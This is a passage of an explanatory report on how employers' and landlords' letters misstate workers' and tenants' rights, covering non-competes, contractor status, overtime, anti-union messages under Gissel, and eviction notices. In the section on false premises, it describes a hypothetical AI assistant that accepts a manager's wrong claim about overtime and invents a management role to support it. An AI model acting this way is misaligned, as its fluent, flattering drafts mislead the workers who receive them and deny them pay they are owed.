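The letter had less effect on people who had seen the clause from the start. The researchers' explanation is that a visible clause drives away cautious people, so those who still sign tend to doubt that anyone will enforce it. When the clause is hidden, cautious people sign too, and they are frightened when they learn about it later.

Most recruiters who replied to the letter just acknowledged it. One wrote, "The risk is too high, hopefully in the future we may cross paths again." Another five asked Firm A whether they had to give up other work they were already doing. The researchers had arranged for the firm to excuse anyone in that position, and it told all five they could continue.

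The researchers also estimated how much extra pay would have offset the effect after the letter: about $29 an hour for a salient clause and $50 for a hidden one. The $50 is more than Firm B's average offer of $44.50. Both figures are rough, because Firm B tried just two rates of pay.

### The same effect where the clause was void

The letter is more troubling because it may also deter workers whose clause no court would enforce. About 30% of the recruiters in the pool Firm A invited from lived in states that don't enforce non-competes. Cowgill and colleagues found no meaningful difference between these recruiters and the rest in how much the clause reduced their work for Firm B.

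The contract's choice of Florida law and Florida courts complicates this result. A careful recruiter in California might have wondered whether Florida's rules applied to her, especially as California's ban on enforcing clauses signed elsewhere had not yet taken effect in 2023. But few recruiters can have considered this, because the reference to a Florida court was on the same seventh page that many had skimmed or skipped.

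Earlier survey evidence is consistent with the experiment. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, found that workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and moved to competitors less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. These workers searched for jobs and received offers about as often as others did, but many turned down offers from competitors and gave the non-compete as an important reason. They cited it more often if they thought a lawsuit or court enforcement was likely. The survey alone can't prove that the clauses caused any of this, but the experiment makes it more plausible that they did.

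### What workers believe, and when employers remind them

Most workers have little reason to know their state's law on non-competes. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe their non-competes are enforceable even when they clearly are not. Those who believed this also thought their employer was more likely to sue them if they joined a competitor. Prescott and Starr conclude that this mistake probably leads some employees to pass up better jobs.

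Employers may help sustain the mistaken belief that the clause is enforceable. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, an earlier version of the same article reports that workers who had an unenforceable non-compete and an offer from a competitor were about 40 percentage points more likely to have received a reminder of the clause. An employer may send a reminder because it hears about the offer, or a worker with an offer may ask about the clause and get a reminder in reply. Either way, reminders tend to reach workers who could miss out on a new job if they believe the clause binds them.

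All this evidence concerns messages that people wrote. No experiment has compared them with letters drafted by an AI assistant, and there is no obvious reason why a worker would respond very differently to the same words. But an assistant could increase the number of letters, because a small firm that would never have paid a lawyer to write to a departing salesperson can now get a formal letter in a minute.

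Freelance recruiters also had less at stake than most employees. A recruiter who turned down Firm B usually gave up an hour's work, while someone like Dana might give up years of better salary. That gives her a stronger reason to ignore the letter, but a lawsuit would also frighten her more, and it is hard to say which would matter more.

In other ways the experiment may understate the harm. Nobody sued, and Firm B kept inviting recruiters whatever their contracts contained. An ordinary competitor may be less willing to hire someone with a non-compete. The Economic Innovation Group mentions firms that won't hire even a junior worker who has one, though they know it is probably unenforceable. A letter to Dana's new employer could therefore lose Dana the job even if she ignored the letter sent to her.

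### The employer's interest in its secrets

An employer has good reason to worry when someone with access to its prices, customers or plans joins a rival. Over 90% of US firms that use non-competes say they use them to protect client lists, according to a government report that Cowgill and colleagues cite. A non-compete is much easier to police than the usual alternative, a confidentiality agreement, because an employer can easily find out where a former worker is now employed but can seldom see what she tells her new colleagues.

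The experiment gave recruiters an easy way to leak résumés. Each recruiter already had eight from Firm A, which they had promised to keep confidential, when Firm B asked them to suggest one or two good candidates. The researchers made small changes to the text of these résumés so that they could recognise any that reached Firm B.

Only about 4% of the recruiters who had worked for Firm A passed one on. The experts were far off here too, having predicted 27% to 38% before the reminder, depending on the contract. Recruiters with a non-compete leaked about as often as those without one, before and after the letter.

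As the researchers say, the experiment rules out even small effects on leaks in percentage points, but leaks were so rare that a small effect could still be a large share of them. Before the letter, about 3% of recruiters without a non-compete had leaked, and the margin of error is wide enough that a salient clause could have prevented up to about half of those leaks. The experiment also tested only a simple kind of secret, a résumé. It didn't test whether a confidentiality agreement would stop an engineer from using what she remembers of a former employer's design.

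Even so, the result weakens the case for sending a non-compete letter to someone like Dana. If her employer is worried about its customer list, it can remind her that the list is confidential. If she takes the list, the employer can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that applies in California too. That law doesn't let a court keep her out of a job merely because of what she knows.

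### Three letters to Dana

Her manager could write to her in at least three ways.

| Letter | Main sentence | What Dana is likely to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality reminder | "Our customer records and prices stay confidential after you leave, so please return any copies." | She can take the job but has to leave the files behind. |
| Claim that the clause binds her | "Your agreement prohibits you from working for a competitor for 12 months." | Taking the job would break a valid contract. |
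| Threat to sue | "If you start at the new company, we will take you to court." | Taking the job will mean a lawsuit that she may not be able to afford, even if she would win. |

The confidentiality reminder leaves Dana with a true belief, as long as the duty is reasonable. But a confidentiality term can be so broad that it works like a non-compete. In *Brown v. TGS Management Co.* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce terms that would have kept a trader from using almost anything he knew about his field. If Dana's employer claimed that everything she had learned about selling dental supplies was secret, the letter would have much the same effect as telling her that the non-compete binds her.

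That claim is harder to judge because Dana's agreement does contain those words. But she will read the sentence as a statement about what she may do, and in California that statement is false. Apart from an added warning that the firm would monitor compliance, Firm A's reminder was very close to this letter, so the experiment suggests that a letter can change what people do without openly threatening them.

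The manager may send this letter in good faith. He may have found the contract when he took over the business, and the assistant may not have told him that the clause is void.

No experiment has tested the open threat. It might deter more people, since workers who feared a lawsuit were more likely to turn down a competitor's offer in the survey by Starr and colleagues. It might also backfire, because a worker who expects to be in court soon has a strong reason to see a lawyer, who would quickly tell her that the clause is void. The milder letter gives her less reason to see one. In California, the threat is also the riskiest of the three for the employer, since it is very likely an attempt to enforce the clause.

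### Whether a correction helps

An accurate letter might undo any effect of a misleading one and free Dana to take the job. Prescott and Starr tested this by telling employees whether their non-competes were enforceable, which changed what the employees believed and expected to do. But some who learned that theirs was unenforceable still counted it as a factor in whether to take a new job. They may have felt bound by a promise, or worried that their employer would sue anyway.

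In the last stage of the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the employer, Firm A, sent recruiters letters releasing them from the non-compete about three months early, in random order, while Firm B advertised another job. Among recruiters who had received the advertisement, 25% of those still under the clause applied, compared with 34% of those already released. Of those who had never had a non-compete, about 42% applied.

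In its release, Firm A gave up a restriction it had claimed, while California employers had to admit in their notices that they never had one. But both messages come from the only party that could sue, which may make them more convincing than the same information from a researcher or a website. If Dana's manager wrote that the company would not enforce the clause and asked her only to return the customer list, she would have little reason left to fear taking the job.

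## What do employers' messages get wrong about pay, overtime and contractor status?

Dana's manager could quote a clause Dana had signed, although California law made it void. Similarly, an employer's letter about pay can match a worker's paperwork exactly and still misstate what the employer owes her. Her contract may call her a freelancer and her payslip may call her wage a salary, but her rights under US wage law depend mostly on what she does, how her employer pays her and where she works.

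### "You are a contractor because you signed as one"

The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the main federal law on wages, entitles most employees to at least $7.25 an hour and to time and a half after 40 hours in a week. Independent contractors, who run their own businesses, are entitled to neither. Treating an employee as a contractor, called *misclassification*, can also deprive her of unemployment insurance, compensation for injuries at work and the employer's payment of half her Social Security and Medicare taxes, according to the Department of Labor's *Myths and Facts*.

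Under the FLSA, a signed contractor agreement, a 1099 (the tax form on which businesses report payments to contractors) and common industry practice are all irrelevant to whether a worker is a contractor. The claim that signing the agreement made her a contractor is half true because many people who sign such agreements really are in business for themselves. The agreement can also be one relevant fact among several for federal tax purposes, and a worker can be a contractor under one law and an employee under another.

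Under the FLSA's *economic reality test*, a worker is an employee if she depends on the employer for work and a contractor if she is in business for herself. A 2021 rule gave two of the test's factors the most weight, and a 2024 rule replaced it with six factors of equal standing. In May 2025 the Department of Labor stopped applying the 2024 rule in its own investigations. The department's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on 19 November, largely restores the 2021 approach.

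The new rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to *It's Final* (2026), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. Until then, the 2024 rule still applies in private lawsuits. The new rule lists five factors, and the first two usually matter most.

| Factor | Points towards employee | Points towards contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work | The business sets her schedule or workload, or stops her working for others. | She chooses her hours and projects and can work for competitors. |
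| Opportunity for profit or loss | She can earn more only by working longer or faster. | Her business decisions or investments affect what she earns. |
| Skill | The job needs no special skill, or the business trains her. | She brings specialised skills with her. |
| Permanence | The work is continuous or has no planned end. | The work is occasional or has a fixed end. |
| Place in production | Her work is part of the business's integrated production process. | Her work is separable from that process. |

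The National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) reports that if control and opportunity for profit both indicate the same status, the other three factors are "highly unlikely" to outweigh them. The parties' actual practice also counts for more than what their contract permits. For example, a clause that lets a worker turn down jobs carries little weight if the company stops using everyone who does.

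Duane Morris expects the new rule to make it easier for businesses to treat workers as contractors. The 2024 rule counted supervision through technology as possible evidence of control. In one of the new rule's examples, a delivery app tracks its drivers' location and deactivates those who cancel too often. Under the rule, neither practice suggests employment. But the new rule binds only the department's investigators, and courts can interpret the statute themselves.

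### The stricter ABC test

Some states start by assuming that a worker is an employee. Under California's *ABC test*, the business has to prove all of the following, as the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test* sets out:

- A: the worker is free from its control, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: her work is outside the usual course of its business.
- C: she customarily works in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

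Suppose Ines decorates cakes every week for a bakery in San Diego. She chooses her hours, sets her own prices, buys her own equipment and works for three other bakeries. Both core factors of the new federal rule favour treating her as a contractor. Under California law she is probably an employee, because decorating cakes is part of a bakery's usual business, so the bakery fails part B. The bakery would pass part B if it hired a plumber to fix a leak in its bathroom.

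Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey have similar tests. California exempts some workers, including licensed architects, engineers and accountants, who fall under an older test that balances several factors, according to UC San Diego's hiring guidance. In 2020 the state's voters also approved separate rules that let app-based transport and delivery companies treat their drivers as contractors. The reasoning in "you signed as a contractor, so you are one" is wrong everywhere, but Ines may still be a contractor under federal law and an employee under her state's.

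### "Salaried staff get no overtime"

A salary alone doesn't remove the right to overtime. The most common exemption covers executive, administrative and professional employees, and most of them must meet both a salary test and a duties test. The salary test requires a fixed salary of at least $684 a week, which the Department of Labor (2026) confirmed in May. A court struck down higher thresholds in November 2024, but they stayed in the printed federal regulations for another eighteen months.

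The duties test depends on the type of job. An exempt executive mainly manages a business or department, regularly directs at least two other employees, and can hire and fire or has real influence over those decisions. An exempt administrator does office work connected with running the business and uses independent judgment on significant matters. Exempt professionals need advanced knowledge or creative talent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) Exemption for Executive, Administrative, and Professional (EAP) Employees* (2026) also lists special cases: doctors, lawyers and teachers don't have to meet the salary test, and people who earn at least $107,432 a year face an easier duties test.

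Nadia, an invented "assistant manager", works at a shoe shop in Texas, where the federal overtime rule applies. She earns $800 a week and works 48 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. Her salary is high enough for her to be exempt from overtime, but she fails the duties test because she spends nearly all her time serving customers and restocking shelves, and the shop manager does the hiring and sets the shifts. When she asks about overtime, the manager emails her, "As a salaried employee, you are not eligible."

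The amount that sentence costs her depends on how many hours her salary was meant to cover. Her regular rate is the salary divided by those hours, under the federal regulation that FindLaw (2025) reproduces. The compliance company J. J. Keller explains that if the salary already covers some hours beyond 40, the employer owes only an extra half of the regular rate for those hours.

| Hours the $800 covers | Regular rate | Unpaid overtime per week | Unpaid overtime per year |
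|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $20.00 | 8 hours at $30.00: $240.00 | $12,000 |
| 45 | $17.78 | 5 hours at $8.89 and 3 at $26.67: $124.44 | $6,222 |
| 48 | $16.67 | 8 hours at $8.33: $66.67 | $3,333 |

If she was hired for a 40-hour week, the shop underpays her by $12,000 a year, more than a quarter of her $40,000 pay for those 50 weeks. If the manager had known the rule from the start, he might have kept her to 40 hours, and she would have had more free time instead of more money. But she has already worked the extra hours, so the shop owes her for them.

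A worker who believes the email for a long time can also find it harder to recover the lost pay. Under the FLSA, she can normally claim only the last two years of unpaid overtime, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. If Nadia waits four years to sue, she can claim only $24,000 of the $48,000 she is owed, or $36,000 if the violation was wilful. A court will usually double the amount she can claim, unless the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was obeying the law.

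State law can be more generous. California requires a much higher salary for the exemption, $1,352 a week in 2026, so Nadia would be entitled to overtime there even if she really ran the shop.

### "We may deduct this from your last pay"

Employers must withhold taxes and obey court orders to pay a worker's creditors out of her wages. They can also often recover an advance on wages. Their claim to deduct money for a broken tablet, a missing uniform or a till shortage is more doubtful.

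Under federal law, a deduction for an item that mainly benefits the employer can't reduce a worker's pay below the minimum wage. Suppose a courier who earns $9 an hour works 40 hours in his last week and has dropped a $400 company tablet. He has earned $360, and the minimum wage for those hours is $290, so federal law allows a deduction of at most $70.

The worker's state may not allow any deduction. New York doesn't let employers deduct for breakages even if the worker agrees. In California, an employer can't charge a worker for an ordinary accident, and can deduct for breakages or cash shortages only if the worker acted dishonestly, wilfully or with gross negligence. In Britain, an employer can make a deduction only if a statute, the contract or the worker's earlier written consent allows it. British shops can normally take no more than a tenth of a worker's gross wages for missing cash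 or stock on any payday except the worker's last.

Employers also can't reduce exempt employees' fixed salaries because of the quality of their work. An employer that regularly docks managers' pay for mistakes may therefore lose the exemption and owe them overtime.

An employer can sometimes pay less than the usual salary without really making a deduction. *29 C.F.R. Subpart D* gives the example of a nonexempt worker with a salary of $200 for a 40-hour week, who can be paid $180 if she works only 36 hours. A final payslip may be lower for a lawful reason that the letter describes badly. To check the reduction, the worker needs to know the amount, the reason and the legal basis, and "we may deduct this" gives her none of them.

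### "You may not discuss your pay"

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to discuss their pay with colleagues, whether or not they have a union. An employer that bans these discussions or punishes an employee for them usually breaks that law, even if the employee signed a confidentiality clause.

The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, most supervisors, farm workers or domestic workers in private homes, though some state laws protect them. A payroll clerk may discuss her own salary, but her employer can usually stop her from revealing salaries she sees only through her job. An employer can also ban all private conversation during working time, as long as it doesn't single out pay.

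This ban can help hide the other mistakes. Nadia might learn from an assistant manager at another branch who gets overtime that she is due it too. Restricting talk about pay seems to have been common. In a 2010 survey by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, about half of US workers said their employer discouraged or prohibited it.

### What workers know and how often they complain

In *Myths and Facts*, the Department of Labor lists eleven mistaken beliefs about contractor status, such as the idea that a worker can't be an employee if her boss would rather have a contractor. The list suggests that officials often encounter these beliefs, but it doesn't measure how many workers hold them.

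Evidence on complaints is better, though old. *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (Bernhardt and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 4,387 workers in low-wage industries in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Among those who had worked more than 40 hours for an employer in the previous week, 76% had not received the overtime pay the law required. About one in five of all the workers surveyed had complained to their employer or tried to form a union in the past year, and 43% of those reported retaliation.

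Another fifth had a serious problem at work but did not complain. Half of them feared losing their job, and 36% thought a complaint would make no difference. These workers knew something was wrong, so a correct letter about the law would not have been enough to get them all to complain. The survey can't show how many others stayed silent because they thought their pay was lawful.

Complaints to the government are rarer still. Weil and Pyles (2005), in *Why Complain?*, estimated that about 130 workers were missing overtime pay for every complaint that reached the federal Labor Department. An employer who sends a false statement about overtime may therefore go years without hearing that it is false, and if he believed it, he will probably go on believing it.

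### How a false premise becomes a fluent letter

Nadia's manager might have asked an assistant: "Nadia wants overtime. She's salaried, so she doesn't get it. Write her a friendly email explaining this." He treats it as settled that salaried staff don't get overtime, and asks for an email based on that assumption without asking whether it's true.

A plausible draft would thank Nadia for her question and continue, "Because you hold a salaried management position, you are exempt from overtime under the Fair Labor Standards Act." The manager mentioned neither a management position nor the Act. The assistant made his explanation sound complete by adding the fact that would make the exemption apply. If Nadia looks up the rule, she will find that managers can be exempt, and the email will seem more reliable than the manager's own sentence would have.

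Researchers have seen chatbots accept false legal premises. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots questions such as why a particular judge had dissented in a case in which the judge had not dissented. The chatbots often answered as if the dissent existed. The study tested models from 2023 on questions about court cases, so the results don't measure how often a current assistant would repeat a false claim about overtime.

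An assistant can catch a mistake about the law more easily than a mistake about the facts. It can recognise that "She's salaried, so she gets no overtime" misstates the law without knowing anything else about Nadia. "She runs the shop and hires the staff" may also be false, but the legal rule applied to it is correct, so only someone who knows the shop can spot the error. The assistant could ask what she does all day, but it would still depend on the manager's answer.

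If the manager is mistaken, a correction may be all he needs. He can check Nadia's duties, pay what the shop owes her and avoid a larger bill later. The Labor Department runs a programme, PAID, through which employers can report and settle their own underpayments.

A manager who already knows that Nadia is due overtime learns nothing from the correction. He may ask for the sentence anyway, or replace it with "your salary reflects your full responsibilities", which is too vague to disprove easily and may still stop her asking. His first request could have been identical to the mistaken manager's, so his reply to the correction may be the first sign that he knows the claim is false. If he still insists on the claim, the correction could later help Nadia show that the violation was wilful and claim a third year of pay.

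## When does an employer's message against a union break the law?

The shoe shop that employs Nadia would usually break federal law if it forbade her to discuss her pay. If she and her colleagues tried to form a union, the shop could lawfully write to them all to argue against it. US law protects even a very one-sided letter as long as it contains no threat, but a few words can turn an argument into a threat.

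### What employers may and may not write

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to form or join a union, or to stay out of one. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with that right, or to restrain or coerce employees who use it. Under Section 8(c), an employer's "views, argument, or opinion" can't count as evidence of a violation if the message contains "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, applies these provisions and runs hundreds of elections a year in which workers vote on whether to have a union.

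Labour lawyers often sum up the limits as four things an employer may not do. Nadia's manager could break each rule in one sentence:

- Threaten: "If the union wins, we'll cut everyone's hours."
- Interrogate: "Tell me who has signed a union card."
- Promise: "Vote no, and you'll all get a raise in June."
- Spy: "We know who went to Tuesday's meeting."

The last sentence is unlawful even if nobody watched the meeting, because it makes workers think the company is watching them. The promise is a legal problem too, even though it sounds generous. In *NLRB v. Exchange Parts Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that improved benefits shortly before a vote, because workers would understand that an employer who can grant benefits can also take them away.

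Questions about the union are harder to judge because the NLRB considers who asks, where and why. A casual question to a worker who openly supports the union may be lawful. A staff survey about support for the union is usually unlawful without safeguards such as a secret ballot, even if an AI assistant words it in a friendly way.

Firing a worker for supporting a union breaks a separate provision, Section 8(a)(3), and usually raises the same questions of motive as other retaliation. A threat during an organising drive to call immigration officers is also unlawful.

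### How Sinclair's warnings became a threat

The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), a decision about four employers. One of them, the Sinclair Company, made wire in Holyoke, Massachusetts. By the end of summer 1965, 11 of its 14 skilled wire weavers had signed cards asking the Teamsters union to represent them.

Sinclair's president told the workers that a long strike in 1952 had almost ruined the company, that it was still on "thin ice" and that another strike could close the plant. He added that their age and narrow skills might make it hard to find other work. He repeated these warnings in letters and pamphlets. Two days before the vote, the company sent out a cartoon of a graveyard. The headstones named local firms that unions had supposedly destroyed, and there was a fresh grave for Sinclair. The union lost seven to six.

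The NLRB found that Sinclair had threatened its workers. It set the election aside and ordered the company to bargain with the union. The Supreme Court agreed, holding that an employer may predict a union's effects if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns probable consequences outside the employer's control. If the employer implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, the statement is a threat.

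Sinclair had no facts to support its prediction. The union had not yet made any demands, so the company had no basis for assuming the union would have to strike. Sinclair also admitted that it couldn't blame unions for the other closures.

The Court held that the president's warning wasn't lawful just because he may have believed it. An employer who says a union "will or may" cause a closure needs proof, so an assistant can't make an unproven claim lawful just by changing "will" to "may".

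The Court also said that the NLRB must take workers' economic dependence on their employer into account when it applies the legal test, because dependent workers pick up hints that other listeners might ignore. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, a lawyer quoted a judge's remark that people in secure professions may not appreciate how vulnerable other workers are to veiled threats.

As an exception, an employer may tell workers that it has already decided to close the plant if they choose a union, but only if that is true. A definite announcement that the plant will close can therefore be lawful where a hint about closing it would not be.

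### Lawful and unlawful sentences side by side

In an invented example, Paul owns a bottling plant in Tennessee, and his 80 workers are about to vote on a union. His largest customer buys 60% of what the plant makes and can end its contract if deliveries stop for two weeks. The union charges $45 a month.

| Subject | Lawful sentence | Unlawful or misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the plant | "If a strike stopped deliveries for two weeks, our largest customer could leave, and we would probably have to lay people off." | "If the union gets in, this plant may not be here next year." |
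| Dues | "The union charges $45 a month, and in Tennessee you don't have to pay it to work here." | "Once the union is in, it will take $200 a month out of your wages." |
| Strikes | "If you strike for higher pay, we can hire permanent replacements." | "If you strike, you will never work here again." |

Paul can support the first sentence about closing with his contract and sales figures, and the customer would decide whether to leave. The sentence would be riskier if he implied that a strike was certain. In the second sentence, the only reason for closing is the union, and Paul decides whether the plant stays open. The workers will probably take the second sentence as a threat, and the NLRB would probably agree.

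The false sentence about dues probably doesn't break federal labour law. In *Midland National Life Insurance Co.* (1982), the NLRB said it would no longer set aside elections merely because one side made misleading statements. It reasoned that workers can recognise campaign propaganda, but it kept an exception for forged documents. A worker who votes no because she expects to lose $200 a month may have no legal remedy.

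The sentence about dues is accurate only in some states. In Illinois, a union contract can require workers to pay the union a fee, so Paul couldn't tell workers there that payment would always be optional.

The first sentence about strikes is true but omits that workers who strike over pay and are permanently replaced are entitled to return as suitable jobs open up, if they have offered to come back without conditions. In *Eagle Comtronics* (1982), the NLRB held that employers don't have to explain this. Many workers probably take "permanent replacements" to mean that strikers lose their jobs for good, and an assistant could prevent this misunderstanding by mentioning the right to return. The second sentence says that strikers do lose their jobs for good, so it denies that right and is probably an unlawful threat.

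### Where the NLRB stands in 2026

The rules can change when the NLRB's members change. For about 40 years, employers could tell workers that a union would stop them from taking problems directly to a manager. In *Siren Retail Corp.* (2024), a case about Starbucks, the NLRB decided to judge such claims case by case and to require a basis in objective fact, according to Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Requests Reversal Of Ban On Employer “Captive Audience” Meetings*. The claim is wrong as a blanket statement because, even with a union, the National Labor Relations Act lets a worker take a grievance to her employer herself, as long as the union can be present when they settle it and the result doesn't conflict with the union contract.

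Five days later, in *Amazon.com Services LLC*, the NLRB banned *captive-audience meetings*, in which workers must listen to their employer's case against a union or face punishment. Such meetings had been lawful since 1948. Employers can still hold voluntary ones, so a memo inviting staff to hear the company's views must leave them free to stay away.

The NLRB may soon overturn both 2024 rulings. Its general counsel, or chief prosecutor, called for this in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), but told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. By tradition, the NLRB needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and Republicans gained a 3–1 majority in August, as Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) reports. The new majority's first change, in September, was to the rules on workers'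 offensive conduct during union activity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims expects more reversals, according to its *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026). In mid-November 2026, however, both rulings were still in force.

Fifteen states also restrict mandatory meetings, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). California's law bars employers from punishing workers who decline to attend meetings or receive messages, including letters, meant to convey the employer's opinion on religion or politics. The law counts the decision to join a union as a political matter. The penalty is $500 per employee for each violation.

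A federal appeals court kept that law blocked on 29 October. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Tallman (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. California had argued that workers' economic dependence on their employers justified the law. The judges replied that no federal appeals court had accepted such dependence as a reason to restrict private speech in a private setting based on its content (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s Captive Audience Ban on Ice*).

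National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit did not give a final ruling on California's captive-audience ban. But Legal 500's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California’s Captive-Audience Ban Violates The First Amendment* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning threatens similar laws in four other western states, and the NLRB's own ban there.

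The ruling is compatible with *Gissel*, in which the Supreme Court considered workers' dependence on their employer when deciding whether the employer's words were a threat. California wanted to use that dependence to justify letting workers avoid lawful opinions as well.

### A stricter rule in Ontario

In Ontario, Canada, employers may express their views on unions as long as they don't use "coercion, intimidation, threats, promises or undue influence". The ban on undue influence goes further than the US rule.

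In 1996, workers at a Wal-Mart store in Windsor, Ontario, asked managers whether the store would close if a union won, and the managers declined to say. The workers then voted against the union by 151 to 43, but in 1997 Ontario's labour board certified it. The board found that the managers had let the workers' fear of closure grow by refusing to answer. In the United States, an employer's silence about closing would rarely count as a threat.

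### How often employers cross the line

Research on these campaigns covers messages and meetings that people prepared without AI assistants. In *Unlawful* (2019), McNicholas and colleagues compared NLRB election records from 2016 and 2017 with the charges that workers and unions filed. Employers were charged with breaking federal law in 41.5% of elections, and with illegally firing a worker in about one in five. The Economic Policy Institute, which published the study, is a think tank partly funded by unions.

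A charge is only an accusation, and a union may file one to put pressure on the company. In a typical year, the NLRB finds merit in somewhat more than a third of charges. But that doesn't mean employers broke the law in only a third of the 41.5%, because one election can produce several charges. Some violations also never lead to a charge.

Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell, drew a random sample of 1,004 union elections held between 1999 and 2003 for *No Holds Barred* (2009), published by the Economic Policy Institute, and surveyed the lead union organiser in 562 of them. Employers held mandatory meetings in 89% of the campaigns, threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 57%, and used one-on-one meetings to question workers about union support in 63%.

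The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has criticised such studies for relying on organisers' accounts. This is a serious weakness because organisers may describe a lawful warning as a threat, especially after losing a union election. Bronfenbrenner also examined NLRB records, which support some of the findings, but her figures are more than 20 years old.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether these messages change votes. Getman, Goldberg and Herman (1976), in *Union Representation Elections*, interviewed more than 1,000 workers in 31 elections. They could predict 81% of votes from workers' views before the campaign, and found no sign that unlawful campaigns worked better than lawful ones. Dickens (1983) reanalysed their data and concluded that employers' campaigns could change enough votes to decide elections. Even a small effect could decide a vote as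 close as Sinclair's.

In *Gissel*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1963 study of union elections that the NLRB had ordered rerun. Unions won 29% of the reruns where the employer had threatened to close or move the plant, and 75% where it had threatened to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union. Fear of closure may last longer than fear of the other threats, though the plants threatened with closure may also have been in worse financial trouble.

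The Act imposes no fines for an unlawful threat. The NLRB usually orders the employer to stop and post a notice, and it may order a new election. In serious cases, it can make the employer bargain with a union that lost the vote. National Law Review reports that the Supreme Court declined to review such an order in October 2026.

### Paid consultants and AI assistants

Many employers hire consultants to plan their campaigns against unions. In 2023 McNicholas and colleagues estimated that US employers spend more than $400 million a year on these consultants, and found that some charge $350 an hour or more. Amazon alone reported paying over $14 million in 2022.

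The public can see only part of this spending. Under a 1959 law, employers and consultants must report agreements to persuade workers about unions, but the law exempts advice. When a consultant only drafts a letter for a manager to send, the Department of Labor has usually counted that work as advice. In 2016 the department issued a rule that would have required reports on such work, but a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule, and the department withdrew it in 2018. A worker who receives a letter from her manager may therefore never learn that a consultant wrote it.

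An AI assistant can draft a similar letter for almost nothing. How often employers use one for this is unknown, because the main campaign studies used data from before ChatGPT existed, and Carey's memorandum doesn't mention AI. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns, used software to score its stores on how likely their workers were to unionise, based on more than two dozen measures. The software helped managers decide which stores to focus on, but it wasn't used to draft messages.

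Using an assistant to draft the message carries a particular risk under *Gissel*, because a prediction is lawful only if the employer has facts to support it. Suppose Paul types, "We lost money last year. Write a strong letter about why a union would hurt us." The assistant might write that higher labour costs could force the plant to close. Paul hasn't said what the union wants or what the plant can afford, so he may have no more basis for that prediction than Sinclair's president had for his.

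### The free-speech case for helping employers

Employers have a good case for getting help with a lawful letter. In a brief for the US Chamber of Commerce and other employer groups in the California case, Maloney, Von Bokern and colleagues (2026) argued that the state was regulating speech and had misunderstood the Supreme Court's decisions on captive audiences. The First Amendment limits governments, so it doesn't oblige an AI company to help Paul, but the reasons for protecting his speech also support helping him.

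Workers may vote differently once they hear Paul's side. The union's organisers may not know that his largest customer can leave after two weeks without deliveries, or may prefer not to mention it. The ballot is secret, so workers can still vote as they like after reading his letter. If AI assistants refused to help, large companies could still pay consultants, but Paul might write the letter himself and make an unlawful threat without realising it.

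The Supreme Court said in *Gissel* that a union election differs from a political one because the employer has power over the voters' jobs, and they may not feel free to disregard what he says. That is a stronger reason to check Paul's draft carefully for threats than to refuse to write him a letter about his customer's contract, because the letter would give the workers accurate information about a real risk to their jobs.

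## What happens when a landlord's letter misdescribes a tenant's rights?

A tenant can lose her home because of a false sentence about her rights that no judge would have accepted. No official reads a landlord's letter unless the landlord or the tenant goes to court, and some tenants move out before that happens. By contrast, after an employer writes to its workers about a union, the NLRB runs the union election and can order a new one.

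### From late rent to a lawful eviction

In most of the United States, Canada and Britain, a landlord can't remove a tenant for unpaid rent without giving notice and then winning a case before a court or tribunal. If the tenant still doesn't leave, an officer removes her.

Suppose Leah rents the top floor of a house in Boston for $1,800 a month, without a fixed-term lease. Her landlord, Victor, lives downstairs. She doesn't pay April's rent, and on 6 April he hands her a notice.

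| Step | What the law provides | A sentence that would mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She gets 14 days. If this is her first such notice in a year, she can keep the tenancy by paying all the rent due within ten days. | "Leave in three days or be locked out." |
| Court claim | Once the 14 days are over, Victor can file an eviction case. Leah can dispute the debt or raise the condition of the flat. | "You waived repairs when you signed, so you have no defence." |
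| Judgment | A judge decides, or the two settle. If Leah doesn't turn up, she will probably lose by default. | "There's no point in coming to court." |
| Enforcement | If Victor wins, he normally waits at least ten days for the eviction order. A sheriff or constable then gives Leah 48 hours' notice. | "I won, so I'm changing the locks tonight." |

Victor has no right to lock Leah out after three days, despite the threat in his letter. Some states, including California, allow a three-day notice for unpaid rent, but when it expires the landlord gains only the right to go to court. If Victor changed the locks himself, he would be committing a crime in Massachusetts and could owe Leah three months' rent or more. Tenants can misread even a correct notice, because they may take "your tenancy ends on 20 April" to mean that they must leave by that date.

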